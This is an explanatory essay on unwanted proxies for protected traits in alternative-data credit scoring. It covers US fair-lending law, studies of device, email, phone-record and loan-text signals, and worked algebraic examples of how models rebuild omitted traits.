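# Unwanted Proxies in Alternative-Data Credit Scoring, and What They Teach About General-Purpose AI Models

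## How a credit model is built, and when a proxy is illegitimate

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender gathers facts about past borrowers, records who repaid, and fits a model that turns the same facts about a new applicant into a score. Traditionally, these facts came from credit bureaus, which keep records of loans, credit cards and missed payments. Many lenders now also use alternative data, which is information not found in a traditional bureau file, such as rent payments, the school an applicant attended, or the phone they use to apply.

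US law bars lenders from deciding by race, sex and certain other characteristics, known as protected traits. A model trained without those traits can still use other facts that stand in for them, because training that rewards only accurate prediction favours whatever improves prediction. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Lenders, regulators and civil-rights groups have argued about proxies in credit for decades, and have developed tests and remedies. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, face a related difficulty because they also train on proxies for what they want.

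### One application, step by step

For example, an online furniture shop in Germany ships goods before customers pay, so every order is in effect a small loan. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 of these purchases and described how the shop decides whom to lend to. The customer registers with a name, an address and an email. One credit bureau confirms that the person exists and has no recent bankruptcy. For baskets above €100, the shop also requests a score from a second bureau, which draws on bank credit history, sociodemographic data and payment records from retailers, phone companies and utilities. The shop combines this score with the customer's digital footprint, the traces a person leaves by visiting or registering on a website, such as device type, email provider and time of day. It screens out anyone whose predicted default rate exceeds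 10%. Everyone else receives the furniture and an invoice, and has 14 days to pay.

Each fact that goes into the calculation is an input. The target is the recorded outcome that the model must predict, here whether the customer failed to pay. To train the model, an analyst takes past customers for whom both are known. In logistic regression, a standard method, the predicted probability of default *p* is

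p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where the x's are the inputs and the b's are weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded defaults as closely as possible. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, which can capture interactions between inputs that no analyst specified. In neither case does any step of the fitting test *why* an input predicts.

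The furniture shop uses the score only to accept or refuse applicants, but many lenders also use it to set the interest rate. Suppose a lender needs an average return of 4% on one-year loans and recovers nothing from defaulters. If an applicant's probability of default is p, the lender must charge the interest rate r for which (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.04. That rate is 9.5% when p is 5% and 15.6% when p is 10%. An input that raises an applicant's predicted risk can therefore make a loan much more expensive even if the lender still approves it.

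### Why lenders look beyond the credit file

Lenders commonly refuse people who have never borrowed because they have no credit history, and so they never acquire one. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the law firm Relman Colfax, the independent monitor of the online lender Upstart, describes this trap and repeats a popular figure of 26 million Americans with no credit record. That figure was too high. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that produced it, had used data that omitted people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cuts that 2010 figure roughly in half and puts the 2020 number at 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults. Another 9.8% of adults had a credit file too thin or too stale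 to score.

The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024) notes that people without credit scores tend to be poorer and younger and are more likely to belong to minorities. So the applicants whom alternative data could help most are also the most at risk if it acts as a proxy for race or age. Some lenders limit this risk by using alternative data only for applicants they would otherwise reject, a practice known as a second look.

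The *Interagency Statement on the Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting* (2019), issued by five federal regulators (the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC), suggested that data directly related to a consumer's finances may carry lower risk than other alternative data. *Keeping Fintech Fair*, a Federal Reserve guide for compliance staff published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives a similar rule of thumb: the more speculative the link with creditworthiness, the higher the risk of unlawful discrimination. Kinds of alternative data can therefore be roughly ranked by how directly they relate to repaying a loan.

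| Type of data | What the lender records | Link to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank cash flow | Income, spending and balances | Direct: whether money is left after the bills |
| Rent, utility and phone bills | Whether payments arrived on time | Close: the same obligation, owed to someone else |
| Education and occupation | School, degree, job | Indirect: through expected earnings |
| Device and email | Phone type, operating system, email provider | Remote: through income or habits that go with them |
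| Shopping, browsing, social contacts | Purchases, sites visited, friends' credit records | Remote, and sometimes through other people's conduct |

Variables less directly related to repayment need closer scrutiny, but that distance alone doesn't make them illegitimate. Rent is closely related to repayment, yet landlords traditionally reported it to credit bureaus only when a tenant fell behind, so the record could hurt tenants but rarely help them. More distant variables can have very odd links to repayment. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit used a behavioural model to penalise customers who paid for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. Those purchases may have predicted trouble with repayment, but online and shopping habits change, so a lender that relies on them has to keep checking that they still predict it.

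### How well a model ranks, and whom it refuses

Lenders usually judge a score by how well it ranks people by risk. The standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If you pick one defaulter and one repayer at random, the AUC is the chance that the model scored the defaulter as riskier. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose the model predicted default rates of 2%, 4% and 9% for three repayers, and 6% and 12% for two defaulters. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only the 6% defaulter against the 9% repayer, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

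Real scores do much worse than that. Berg and colleagues cite 60% as desirable where information is scarce and 70% or more as the goal where it is plentiful. In the consumer-loan samples they compare, credit bureau scores alone reached 59.8% to 68.3%. A conventional score gets roughly a third or more of the pairs wrong, so any new input that reduces the error by a few points is worth money.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model places people. Two models can have the same AUC while one ranks by bank balances and the other by neighbourhood, and the number will not tell them apart. Nor does it reveal who ends up refused. For that, auditors often use the adverse impact ratio:

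adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 300 of 500 Black applicants (60%) and 400 of 500 white applicants (80%), the ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. For interest rates, which are not yes-or-no outcomes, auditors commonly divide the difference between the two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of rates across all applicants.

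Auditors of a fully automated model generally compare raw approval rates, without first matching applicants on creditworthiness. Relman Colfax explain that matching on a risk score would assume the score is justified, when a different score might predict as well with a smaller gap. A practical difficulty is that creditors outside mortgage lending usually have no record of an applicant's race and must estimate it, often from surname and address. Like the AUC, the ratio of approval rates does not identify causes, so a ratio of 0.75 shows that a gap exists but not that anything in the model stands in for race.

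### Three meanings of "proxy"

People in this debate use the word "proxy" for three different things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The training target is itself a proxy. A lender wants, roughly, profitable loans to people who can afford them, but no database records that directly, so the model is trained to predict a recorded outcome such as default within a year. By that measure, a borrower who repays on time by skipping meals counts as a success. The recorded outcome can also be associated with a protected trait, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that any sufficiently accurate model will then reproduce the association. Removing suspicious inputs does not fix either problem, because both come from the target.

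More often, "proxy" refers to an input that stands in for a trait. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) requires that such an input be associated with the trait and that it help produce the prediction. A postcode that the lender stores but that has no influence on the score meets only the first condition, and Tschantz holds that proxy discrimination generally requires the second as well. Several fields that look harmless individually may together track race closely. But many input proxies stand in for something lawful. Berg and colleagues, for example, interpret a customer's device type as an easily collected substitute for income, which the shop would otherwise struggle to observe.

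The remaining meaning of "objective" applies to the trained model as a whole. A credit scorer is a formula and has no goals, so "objective" here means the regularity in the world that the scorer's accuracy depends on. One scorer may predict well because people with savings can absorb a bad month. Another may predict equally well because its inputs sort applicants by race, and race in that country is correlated with wealth. Their developers may have given both the same target and instructions. A model has an illegitimate proxy objective when its accuracy depends on a correlate that its operators are not allowed to use or would not endorse.

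Mathematics alone cannot determine whether a proxy is illegitimate. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) offers algorithms that detect the use of strong predictors of a protected class and repair the model, but deciding which uses are inappropriate requires a normative judgment from outside the algorithms. That judgment varies by country. The German bureau that produces the furniture shop's scores may use gender, age and past addresses, some of which US lending law keeps out of American scores.

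### What US law forbids

The main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which now prohibits credit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance, among other grounds. Lawyers have traditionally interpreted it as prohibiting two kinds of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means deciding by a protected trait, or by a close proxy for it. Even a well-intentioned policy can qualify, and a good business reason may be no defence. Relman Colfax describe the usual understanding of a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. Their examples are small-area location, because American housing is so segregated, and language preference, which correlates with national origin. Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring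 system may use it, but may not count old age against an applicant.

Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. The inquiry has three steps:

1. Does the model produce a disparity, for instance a low adverse impact ratio?
2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting default?
3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity?

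A lender that passes over such an alternative breaks the rule even if its own model is accurate, and equally accurate for every group. This doctrine has been in dispute at the federal level since April 2025, when an executive order made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) then removed this liability from the federal credit rules. Two organisations are challenging that change in court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

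### Equal correlation, unequal standing

An input can correlate with race without being a proxy for it. Income, savings and conventional credit scores all correlate with race in the United States, so removing every correlated input would leave very little. An invented population of 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B shows why correlation is not enough. The two candidate inputs are whether a person has a low income and whether they live in a certain district. Within each group, income and district are unrelated.

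| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with low income | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Share living in the district | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Default rate, low income | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Default rate, higher income | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Default rate, inside the district | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Default rate, outside the district | 5% | 9% | 6.3% |

Low income and living in the district correlate equally with group membership, and both predict default in the population as a whole. Low income also predicts default within each group, but the district does not. Members of group A default 5% of the time whether or not they live in the district. The district predicts default overall only because more of its residents belong to group B, so it is a close proxy and low income is not.

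The adverse impact ratio doesn't distinguish between refusing everyone with a low income and refusing everyone in the district. The first policy would approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.5, and the second would also produce a ratio of 0.5. But using the district raises disparate treatment, where a business reason may not help the lender, while using income raises disparate impact. In a disparate impact case, the lender has a real defense at the second step, because weighing income and expenses is, as the five agencies put it, a well-established part of underwriting. It could still lose at the third step if, for example, cash-flow data identified the low-income applicants who reliably pay.

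In this example, a model given both income and district puts no weight on the district, because income already accounts for everything the district could predict, but the district becomes useful if income is removed. Whether an input acts as a close proxy can therefore depend on what else the lender has measured, which makes it harder to draw up a fixed list of forbidden inputs.

Real inputs are seldom this easy to separate. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the case of a lending algorithm that ignores race but refuses applicants who attended a particular high school. Attendance may help predict later earnings, but it may also be a strong indicator of race. Agencies and courts have not set how much of a variable's predictive value must come from race before "largely" applies. Fagan finds no clear legal test for such variables and suggests that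 lawmakers develop caps on proxy power as courts and model builders learn more about how strong these variables are.

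## What phones, email addresses and online behaviour reveal about borrowers

The high school a person attended can indicate future earnings, race, or both, and the traces people leave on phones and websites are similarly ambiguous. A trace may predict repayment because it reflects ability to pay, since richer people tend to own more expensive phones. It may reflect habits, such as buying on impulse or ignoring calls. Or it may reflect membership of a group that defaults more often for reasons unrelated to the phone, in which case it could be a close proxy for that group. One trace can reflect all three, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes to the prediction.

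### Ten traces at a furniture shop

The German furniture shop recorded ten facts about each customer's digital footprint, which cost almost nothing to collect. Berg and colleagues compared default rates by these facts for the 254,819 purchases in which the customer also had a credit bureau score. They counted a customer as having defaulted if three reminders failed and the shop passed the claim to a debt collector, on average about three and a half months after the order. Customers defaulted on 0.94% of the purchases.

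| What the shop recorded | Lowest default rate | Highest default rate | What it may stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop, 0.74% | Mobile phone, 2.14% | Income |
| Operating system | Macintosh, 0.69% | Android, 1.79% | Income |
| Email provider | T-Online, 0.51% | Yahoo, 1.96% | Income |
| Way to the site | Partner link, e.g. price comparison, 0.64% | Paid advert, 1.11% | Character (impulse buying) |
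| Time of purchase | 6 p.m. to midnight, 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m., 1.97% | Character (self-control) |
| Do-not-track setting | On, 0.88% | Off, 0.94% | Unclear; the gap may be chance |
| Own name in email address | Yes, 0.82% | No, 1.24% | Reputation |
| Number in email address | No, 0.84% | Yes, 1.41% | Reputation, or fraud |
| Name or address typed in lower case | No, 0.84% | Yes, 2.14% | Reputation |
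| Typing error in email address | No, 0.88% | Yes, 5.09% | Reputation |

In a logistic regression, small signals can add up to a large difference in predicted risk. Suppose one customer arrives through a paid advert and orders in the evening on a Windows desktop, using a GMX email address with neither a name nor a number in it. With the weights that Berg and colleagues fitted to the footprint alone, the weighted sum is −4.92, which gives a default probability of 0.7%. A second customer differs only in ordering after midnight (+0.79), on an Android phone (+1.05), with a Yahoo address (+0.75) and typing in lower case (+0.76). The sum rises to −1.57 and the probability to 17%. The shop's limit was 10%, so on these weights alone the second customer would have to pay upfront, although nobody has looked at their income or debts.

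The footprint alone reached an AUC of 69.6%, against 68.3% for the bureau score, and the two together reached 73.6%. Combining them helped so much because their predictions had a correlation of only about 10%. The result also held in an out-of-time test, where the combined model was fitted to purchases from October 2015 to February 2016 and reached an AUC of 73.9% on purchases from August to December 2016.

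The footprint predicted changes in customers' bureau scores as well as whether they would pay for their furniture. Among 17,646 customers who later returned to the shop, bureau scores tended to move towards the footprint's earlier prediction. Where the footprint had predicted a risk of default one percentage point higher than the bureau score did, the bureau score later fell by 0.76 points on its 100-point scale, or by 0.28 points after adjusting for its starting level.

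### Income, character or age

The shop had no income data, so the claim that devices indicate income rests on other research, which found that owning an Apple device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. Berg and colleagues tested how much of their result income could explain by splitting the variables into two sets. Device, operating system and whether the email service was paid or free, all plausible signs of income, reached an AUC of 61.0%. The remaining variables reached 67.4%. That gap mostly reflects the larger number of variables in the second set, but it still means income is unlikely to explain the whole result.

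The labels "character" and "reputation" have weaker support. The reputation explanation for email addresses draws on a finding that firms named after their owners perform better, but naming a firm is very different from choosing an email address. Some of the signal comes from fraud. About 9% of defaults among customers with bureau scores were fraud cases, and fraudsters apparently create addresses in bulk by adding consecutive numbers to the same string. Excluding those cases lowered the footprint's AUC only slightly, to 69.1%.

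The study's best evidence on protected traits concerns age. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), age had an association of 0.16 with email provider and 0.12 with device type, compared with 0.20 for the conventional bureau score. When the researchers controlled for age, sex, region, order size and type of furniture, most of the footprint's weights hardly changed. But the advantage of T-Online customers, who are known to be older and more affluent, shrank from −0.35 to −0.27. Berg and colleagues reasonably conclude that the footprint is not a simple proxy for age, sex or region.

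The shop's data did not include ethnicity, religion or national origin, so Berg and colleagues could not check whether the signals track them. People who learned German as adults might, for instance, omit capitals and make typing errors more often. If so, two of the strongest signals would partly track national origin, and controlling for age and sex would not remove the link. Berg and colleagues warn that lenders using digital footprints are likely to face scrutiny over whether the footprints act as proxies for information that fair-lending laws prohibit them from using. They add that established banks might lobby for stricter rules on the same grounds, to hold back competitors.

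### Call records in South America

Most of the shop's customers already had a bureau score. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) studies a South American country where only 34% of adults had a bank account but 89% of households had a mobile phone. A telecom company there moved 7,068 subscribers from prepaid to monthly billing, in effect giving each about $30 of credit a month. About 11% defaulted, meaning they fell more than 15 days behind. The company had selected customers permissively, accepting people with bad credit records or none. That makes the data unusually informative, because lenders normally observe repayment only among people they have already judged safe.

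The researchers had records of when, where and for how long each person called or texted before the switch, but not what anyone said. From these they computed about 5,500 indicators with some intuitive link to repayment. For example, usage that repeats every month may reflect a monthly salary, and therefore ability to pay, while steady usage may reflect careful budgeting. They left out who each person contacted because they were reluctant to let someone's loan depend on their friends.

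Standard models built on these indicators had an AUC of 71% to 76%, against 51% to 57% for credit bureau data. Part of that lead came from timing. Repayment varied from week to week, and detailed calling patterns can reflect shocks common to a particular week as well as differences between people. When the researchers tested the models on a later group of customers, the AUC dropped to between 60% and 63%. They then built models that compared customers only with others who had switched in the same week. These had a lower initial AUC, 62% to 63%, but it changed less on the later group, where it was 59% to 64%, against 51% to 55% for bureau data. Phone records still predicted repayment better than bureau data, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

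This study also gives a rough idea of how much a proxy for age or sex could improve a model's predictions. A proxy for a trait helps only to the extent that the trait itself is related to the outcome. Being female had a correlation of −0.04 with repayment, so inferring a subscriber's sex would have helped little. Age had a correlation of 0.07, which is also weak, but no weaker than that of the credit bureau's own summary score, at −0.07 (lower scores were better). The best single phone indicator, a measure of how regularly someone texted, reached −0.16. The indicators also included calling patterns on holidays, which might reflect a person's job or religion, but the demographic data covered only age and sex.

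Björkegren and Grissen found broadly similar accuracy for men and women, and for people inside and outside the capital, but the margins of error were wide. Approval rates can still differ between groups when accuracy is similar.

### Apps and call logs in India

Researchers who have both income and phone data can check directly whether a phone signal is merely a substitute for salary. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) draws on both. It covers about 417,000 applications to an Indian lender between February 2016 and November 2018. The lender approved about 272,000 of them. Its customers were mainly young salaried workers borrowing between ₹10,000 and ₹200,000 for up to six months. Applicants gave the lender's app access to information such as which other apps they had installed and how often they called each contact.

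The credit score alone had an AUC of 59%. Installed apps, number of contacts and similar data reached 60.4%, and adding patterns from call logs brought this to 66%. Borrowers without a finance app were about one and a half times as likely to default as those with one. Borrowers with a dating app were 30% more likely to default. Defaulters also concentrated their calls on fewer people and seemed less likely to respond to calls.

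These differences remained after the researchers controlled for salary, age and education. Owning an Apple phone also predicted repayment among people with similar earnings, which weakens the idea that device type is mainly a substitute for income. It is unclear what it does stand for. A finance app may indicate financial know-how, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. A dating app may indicate a taste for going out, but it is also a fairly good sign that someone is single, and US lenders are not allowed to base credit decisions on marital status. Controlling for salary, age and education would not reveal that the app was acting as a proxy for marital status.

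For a random subset of borrowers, the lender also had a detailed report on three months of income and spending. Call-log data predicted repayment better than these reports did, with an AUC of 74% against 59% on borrowers outside the training sample, even though income and spending are more direct evidence of ability to repay. A remote link to repayment is a reason for legal caution, but data with such a link can predict it better than direct financial evidence, which gives lenders a commercial motive to use it.

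### The words in a loan request

Free text can reveal protected traits more openly than any phone record. In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) collected 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, a US site where individuals lend to one another. Applicants could write whatever they liked in a text box next to their verified financial details. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and 35% of those loans defaulted.

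Defaulters wrote more about family, God, hardship and the near future, and pleaded more for help. The researchers illustrate this with two invented applicants who have identical finances and need $2,000 for a roof. One describes a long marriage and two sons, asks for help, blesses the lender and promises to repay. The other mentions a leak and a record of paying bills on time. They estimate that the first applicant is about eight times as likely to default.

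People in financial trouble may ask for help and mention God because they are in trouble, in which case these words can help predict whether they will be able to repay. But religion and marital status are protected traits under US lending law, and a model that lowers scores for "God" or "married" penalises devout or married applicants who are not in trouble. Netzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's writing predicted their age, sex, education and income. A model that reads what applicants write therefore has partial access to all of this information, even if the lender has deleted it from the rest of the file.

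The gain in accuracy was modest, roughly one to two percentage points of AUC over a strong model based on bureau data, according to *NLP and Text Data in Credit*. Netzer and colleagues calculate that it could still raise lenders' return on investment by as much as 5.75%, so lenders may be reluctant to give it up.

Language models have since made text much easier to use. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2024) compared loan assessments written by people and by ChatGPT as additions to conventional data. Both kinds of text contributed to the predictions, and ChatGPT's improved them significantly. The most influential part was ChatGPT's analysis of the borrower's missed payments, which are directly related to repayment. But the effect of important words depended heavily on context, so a lender could not make such a system safe just by banning certain words.

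### Who gains credit

The best argument for these data is that they identify good borrowers whom lenders now turn away. Björkegren and Grissen tested this on people who had received credit. If a lender accepted the safer half of customers with credit histories, 9.7% of the accepted customers would default if it ranked them by bureau data, and 8.3% if it ranked them by phone records. Among people with no credit history, whom bureau data could not rank, those who passed the same phone-based cut-off had a default rate of 6.6%.

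The Indian estimate is larger but less certain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that 42% of the refused applicants had a predicted default risk below 10%, compared with a default rate of 12% among actual borrowers. Because nobody lent to those applicants, the estimate depends on the assumption that they would behave like approved borrowers with similar phones. The estimate is too optimistic if the lender refused them for good reasons that the data did not capture.

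In 2019, the US CFPB published figures for Upstart, whose model uses education, employment and other alternative data. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and approved borrowers paid average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart supplied these results and the CFPB did not replicate them. The comparison also depends on how good the traditional model was. A study of fintech loans by Di Maggio and co-authors also found wider approval of people with little credit history, but its data came from Upstart too, so it does not independently confirm the results.

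Better prediction can change who gets credit without much changing how many people get it. The furniture shop introduced its footprint score on 19 October 2015, and Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before with the six weeks after. For larger orders and customers unknown to the first bureau, where the shop already used a bureau score, the share of customers offered an invoice hardly changed, from 39.0% to 40.1%. Defaults fell from 3.6% to 2.3%. They did not fall similarly around the same date a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Approvals rose slightly among customers with middling bureau scores and fell from 31.6% to 27.5% among those with low ones.

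The shop approved about 10% of customers without a bureau score both before and after the change, but their default rate fell from 11.7% to 6.4%. Before the change, it had judged them by an "address score", based on the average creditworthiness of the area where they lived. In the United States, small-area location is a standard example of a close proxy for race. The email address and device type therefore replaced a measure that would probably have raised greater fair-lending concerns. An auditor who examined only the new inputs would miss this.

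### Whether the gains have lasted

The loans behind these four studies are old. The Prosper requests date from 2007 and 2008, and even the Indian applications stop in November 2018. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the Indian study, maintains that phone data can substitute for traditional credit scores, but none of these studies includes later loans that would show whether the same apps still signal the same risks. Some of the German signals were likely to date quickly. Yahoo and Hotmail were already outdated services in 2016, and the people who still use them today may be quite different from those who used them then. Borrowers may also change their behaviour once they know what a lender looks at.

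Digital lending has lasted. Björkegren and Grissen cite figures showing that 27% of Kenya's population had taken out a digital loan by 2018, and the telecom in their study later adopted a scoring system similar to theirs. But lending on phone data is only one way to bring people into the financial system. In *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality*, Alok and Ghosh (2026) stress the digital identity, universal bank accounts and shared payment system that India built as public infrastructure over a decade. Bank accounts and digital payments can leave a record of income and spending, which a lender could use instead of data on dating apps and late-night purchases, though judging by the Indian loan data, it might lose accuracy by doing so.

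## How training rebuilds a trait that was left out

Deleting race, sex or marital status from a lender's data does not stop a model from learning to use other characteristics in their place. If one group defaults more often for a reason the lender cannot see, any characteristic more common in that group will help predict default, even if it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Training will then give that characteristic weight in the model, whether or not the lender intends it or knows about it. A short algebraic calculation gives the size of the effect.

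### The weight an input borrows

Statisticians call the effect omitted-variable bias. Let y be default (1 if the borrower defaults, 0 if not), x an input such as owning an old phone, and g the protected trait (1 for members of group B, 0 for members of group A). Suppose that, apart from a constant, default depends on both:

y = βx + γg + error

Here β is the difference the input makes among people of the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same x. The error term covers everything else and is unrelated to x and g.

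Now the lender deletes g and fits a straight line to x alone. The weight that makes the squared errors smallest is b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x), where the variance measures how much x varies and the covariance measures how far x and y move together. Substituting the expression for y gives

Cov(x, y) = β · Var(x) + γ · Cov(x, g)

The error term drops out because it is unrelated to x. Dividing by Var(x) gives the weight:

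b = β + γ · Cov(x, g) / Var(x)

The first term is the input's own effect, and the second is the missing trait's effect multiplied by how strongly x indicates the trait. The second term is zero only if the trait predicts nothing once x is known, or if x is unrelated to the trait. Collecting more borrowers doesn't help, because a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the sum of the two terms. Logistic regression and machine-learning models don't follow the formula exactly, but they are also fitted to recorded defaults, so they pick up the same signal.

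### An old phone and an overdraft

Imagine an invented population has 500 people in group A and 500 in group B. Repayment depends on whether a person has savings to fall back on. People with a low savings buffer default 20% of the time and people with a high one 5% of the time, whichever group they belong to. The lender cannot see anyone's savings. Because 60% of B and 20% of A have a low buffer, 14% of B and 8% of A default.

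The lender can see two other things. The first is whether the applicant uses an old phone, as 80% of B and 20% of A do. Within each group, having an old phone is unrelated to savings. The second is a flag for a recent overdraft. In both groups, 70% of people with a low buffer and 10% of people with a high one have this flag.

| Default rate | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 8% | 14% | 12.8% |
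| Newer phone | 8% | 14% | 9.2% |
| Overdraft flag | 14.5% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| No overdraft flag | 6.2% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

A lender without group labels sees only the last column, where old-phone users default 3.6 points more often than others. The formula gives the same figure. Phone age doesn't predict default within a group, so β is 0. The groups' default rates differ by 6 points, so γ is 6. And 80% of old-phone users belong to B, compared with 20% of everyone else, so Cov(x, g) / Var(x) is 0.6. Multiplying 6 by 0.6 gives 3.6 points, all of which come from the difference between the groups.

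If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it refuses every old-phone user. It approves 80% of A and 20% of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. Yet the 400 members of B it refuses are exactly as likely to repay as the 100 it accepts.

The overdraft flag also correlates with group membership, since 46% of B and 22% of A have it, but it separates safer from riskier borrowers within each group. In a model without g, its weight is 9.6 points, of which about 8.6 come from differences within the groups and only 1 from the missing trait. If the lender refuses everyone with the flag, it approves 78% of A and 54% of B, a ratio of 0.69. It also approves more people at a lower default rate than under the phone rule, 660 at 7.7% compared with 500 at 9.2%.

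An input can be partly a proxy. The phone is a close proxy because all of its predictive value comes from its correlation with the group, compared with only about a ninth for the overdraft flag. Most real inputs will fall somewhere between the two.

### When the proxy is unavoidable

Adding a better input does not necessarily stop a model from using a bad one. If the lender trains on the phone and the overdraft flag together, the phone's weight only falls from 3.6 points to 2.3. The flag is an imperfect sign of savings, so group membership still has some predictive value after the model accounts for the flag, and the phone still indicates group membership.

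In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking practice that is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. Historically, firms did this on purpose, for example by refusing to lend in Black neighbourhoods. Prince and Schwarcz argue that algorithms will do it without anyone intending it, and that this is "virtually inevitable" whenever a forbidden trait carries predictive information that permitted data cannot capture more directly.

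Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, genetic variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of those cancers. If the model took genetic risk into account, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. If the model took race into account instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. The insurer's pricing may therefore harm Black customers disproportionately even though membership is not a proxy for race. Auditors can test whether an input is a proxy for a particular trait by checking whether it still predicts the outcome when that trait is held fixed.

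Whether better data can fix the problem depends on why the trait predicts repayment. In the phone example, group membership matters only because savings are hidden, so a lender that measured savings would not need to know the group. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) contrasts this with traits that may themselves affect repayment. Age and reliance on public assistance plausibly affect a borrower's future income, and marital status may affect whether someone defaults when their house is worth less than the mortgage. For such traits, richer data makes the problem worse, because a model can reconstruct the trait more accurately, and doing so still improves its predictions.

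"Virtually inevitable" refers to whether a model will use proxies, not how much they matter. The borrowed weight is the product of two factors, so it is small if either is small. Among the South American phone subscribers, sex had so little to do with repayment that a proxy for it would have had almost no borrowed weight. Prince and Schwarcz's argument is strongest where groups differ substantially in risk and the lender has only poor measures of the cause.

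### Many weak signals

A lender that discovers the problem with phones may delete that input. Suppose it also records applicants' email providers, and that 70% of B and 30% of A use a certain one. Within each group, using that provider is unrelated to savings and to phones. In a model with only the phone and the provider as inputs, the phone has a weight of 3.2 points and the provider 1.6. When the model is retrained without the phone, the provider's weight rises to 2.4. The gap between the two groups' average scores falls from 2.6 points to 1.0, but a less obvious proxy has partly replaced the phone, as Prince and Schwarcz predict will happen when regulators ban the obvious ones.

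With enough inputs, a model can rebuild the trait even if no single input looks suspicious. Suppose there are 25 yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of B and 40% of A. Within each group, the facts are unrelated to savings and to one another. Guessing a person's group from one fact would be right 60% of the time. Guessing B whenever more than half of the 25 facts are true, and A otherwise, would be right about 85% of the time. With 100 such facts, the same method would be right about 98% of the time.

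For inputs like these, which predict nothing within a group, a linear model's average scores for the two groups differ by

gap in average scores = γ × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that all the inputs explain together. One weak fact explains 4% of it, so the gap is 0.24 points. Twenty-five explain 51%, and the gap grows to 3.1 points, about half of the true 6-point difference. Meanwhile, the weight on each individual fact *falls*, from 1.2 points to 0.6. A reviewer who read down the list of weights looking for a bad one would find less to object to in the model that discriminates more.

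For this reason, some computer scientists no longer define a proxy as a single input. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson look for a component of the model's behaviour that correlates closely with the protected trait. In the example, that component would be the weighted sum of the 25 facts, even though each fact has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group.

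### The input fallacy

Gillis tested how much this happens with ordinary lending data. The data came from Boston mortgage applications and included more than 40 variables, mostly the kind lenders have always used. Gillis simulated the lender with a machine-learning model trained on 2,000 borrowers. The applications did not include repayment records, so Gillis also simulated defaults, starting with a model of which applications lenders had rejected and then adjusting the default rate to match published statistics.

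Gillis removed age from the data and predicted it from the remaining variables with an AUC of 84%. The age variable recorded only whether an applicant was older or younger than the median for the area. For marital status, the AUC was 90%. Neither result depends on the simulated defaults, and the predictions used no data on phones, browsing or shopping habits. A lender with such data would probably predict both traits more accurately.

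Gillis then removed race, and the model predicted higher risks for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. Also removing the ten variables most closely correlated with race narrowed the gap between the median predictions but did not close it. The gap narrowed partly because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less between any two borrowers.

The two results support different conclusions, although they are often conflated. The first proves that the data contain enough information to reconstruct a trait, but not that a model predicting loan defaults uses it. The second proves that a gap remains after inputs are deleted, but a gap can also come from inputs that measure real differences in risk, as the overdraft flag does. Because the defaults were simulated, the size of the gap is weak evidence about actual lenders.

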